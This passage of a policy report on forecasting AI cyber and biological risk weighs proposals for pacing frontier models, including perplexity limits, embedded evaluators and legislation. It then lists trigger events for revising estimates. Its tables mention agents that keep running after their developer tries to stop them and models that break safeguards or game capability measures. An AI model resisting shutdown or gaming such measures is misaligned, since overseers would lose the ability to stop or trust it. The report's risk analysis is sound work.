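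It is hard to decide when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. If Kaplan is right, a model could become much better at hacking while staying under the limit.

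Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies set the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He says evaluators at an AI company would either depend on its funders for competitive salaries or earn far less than the people they monitor, in which case they might hope to join them. He thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

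Amodei's November proposal for legislation partly answers Karpf, who wrote in September. Until a legislature passes something like it, the promises remain voluntary. An assessor should therefore not add a year to an arrival date for a company's promise to slow down, but could reasonably add some time for a law with independent inspectors and penalties. Karpf's argument is not a reason to reject the evaluators themselves, since even a weak outside check may reveal an incident that would otherwise stay secret.

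| Response | What it changes | When an assessor can count on it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping new models closed | Lengthens L | While no developer publishes an equivalent and nobody steals the model |
| Resilience spending | Uses L and may shorten D | When the defence works in a realistic exercise |
| Pacing the frontier | Makes A later | When rivals, including open-weight developers, also slow down |
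| Limits tied to safeguards | Makes A wait for D | When the measure tracks the dangerous capability |

### Events that should change the estimate

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk because two models had solved Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. The NCSC acted on this test result without waiting for attacks to rise. An assessor can prepare for such results by deciding beforehand which events will lead them to revisit an estimate and which term of the formula each event affects.

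| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A closed model passes a test that every earlier model failed | Set A to the present and recalculate the starting date |
| An open-weight model matches a closed one in under 4 months or takes more than 7 | Change L for cyberattacks |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | Treat L as over for that capability |
| Somebody steals a leading model, or breaks its safeguards in a way others can copy | Set L to zero for those attackers |
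| A laboratory trial finds that AI greatly increases novices' success | Raise the biological risk and review which defences are late |
| Agents keep running after their developer tries to stop them | Bring forward the dates for loss of control |
| A vaccine plant, screening law or network upgrade falls behind schedule | Lengthen D |
| Models repeatedly fail against networks with human defenders | Lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and perhaps move A later |

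An assessor who lists only bad news will only ever shorten an estimate, so the list should include events that would lengthen it. For example, if two generations of open-weight models failed to match Mythos 5 at writing exploits, defenders could assume a longer buffer for that skill than for attacks on networks. A fixed review date is also useful in case nobody notices a trigger. New evidence made both of AISI's doubling-time estimates out of date within about three months, so an annual review would have come too late each time.
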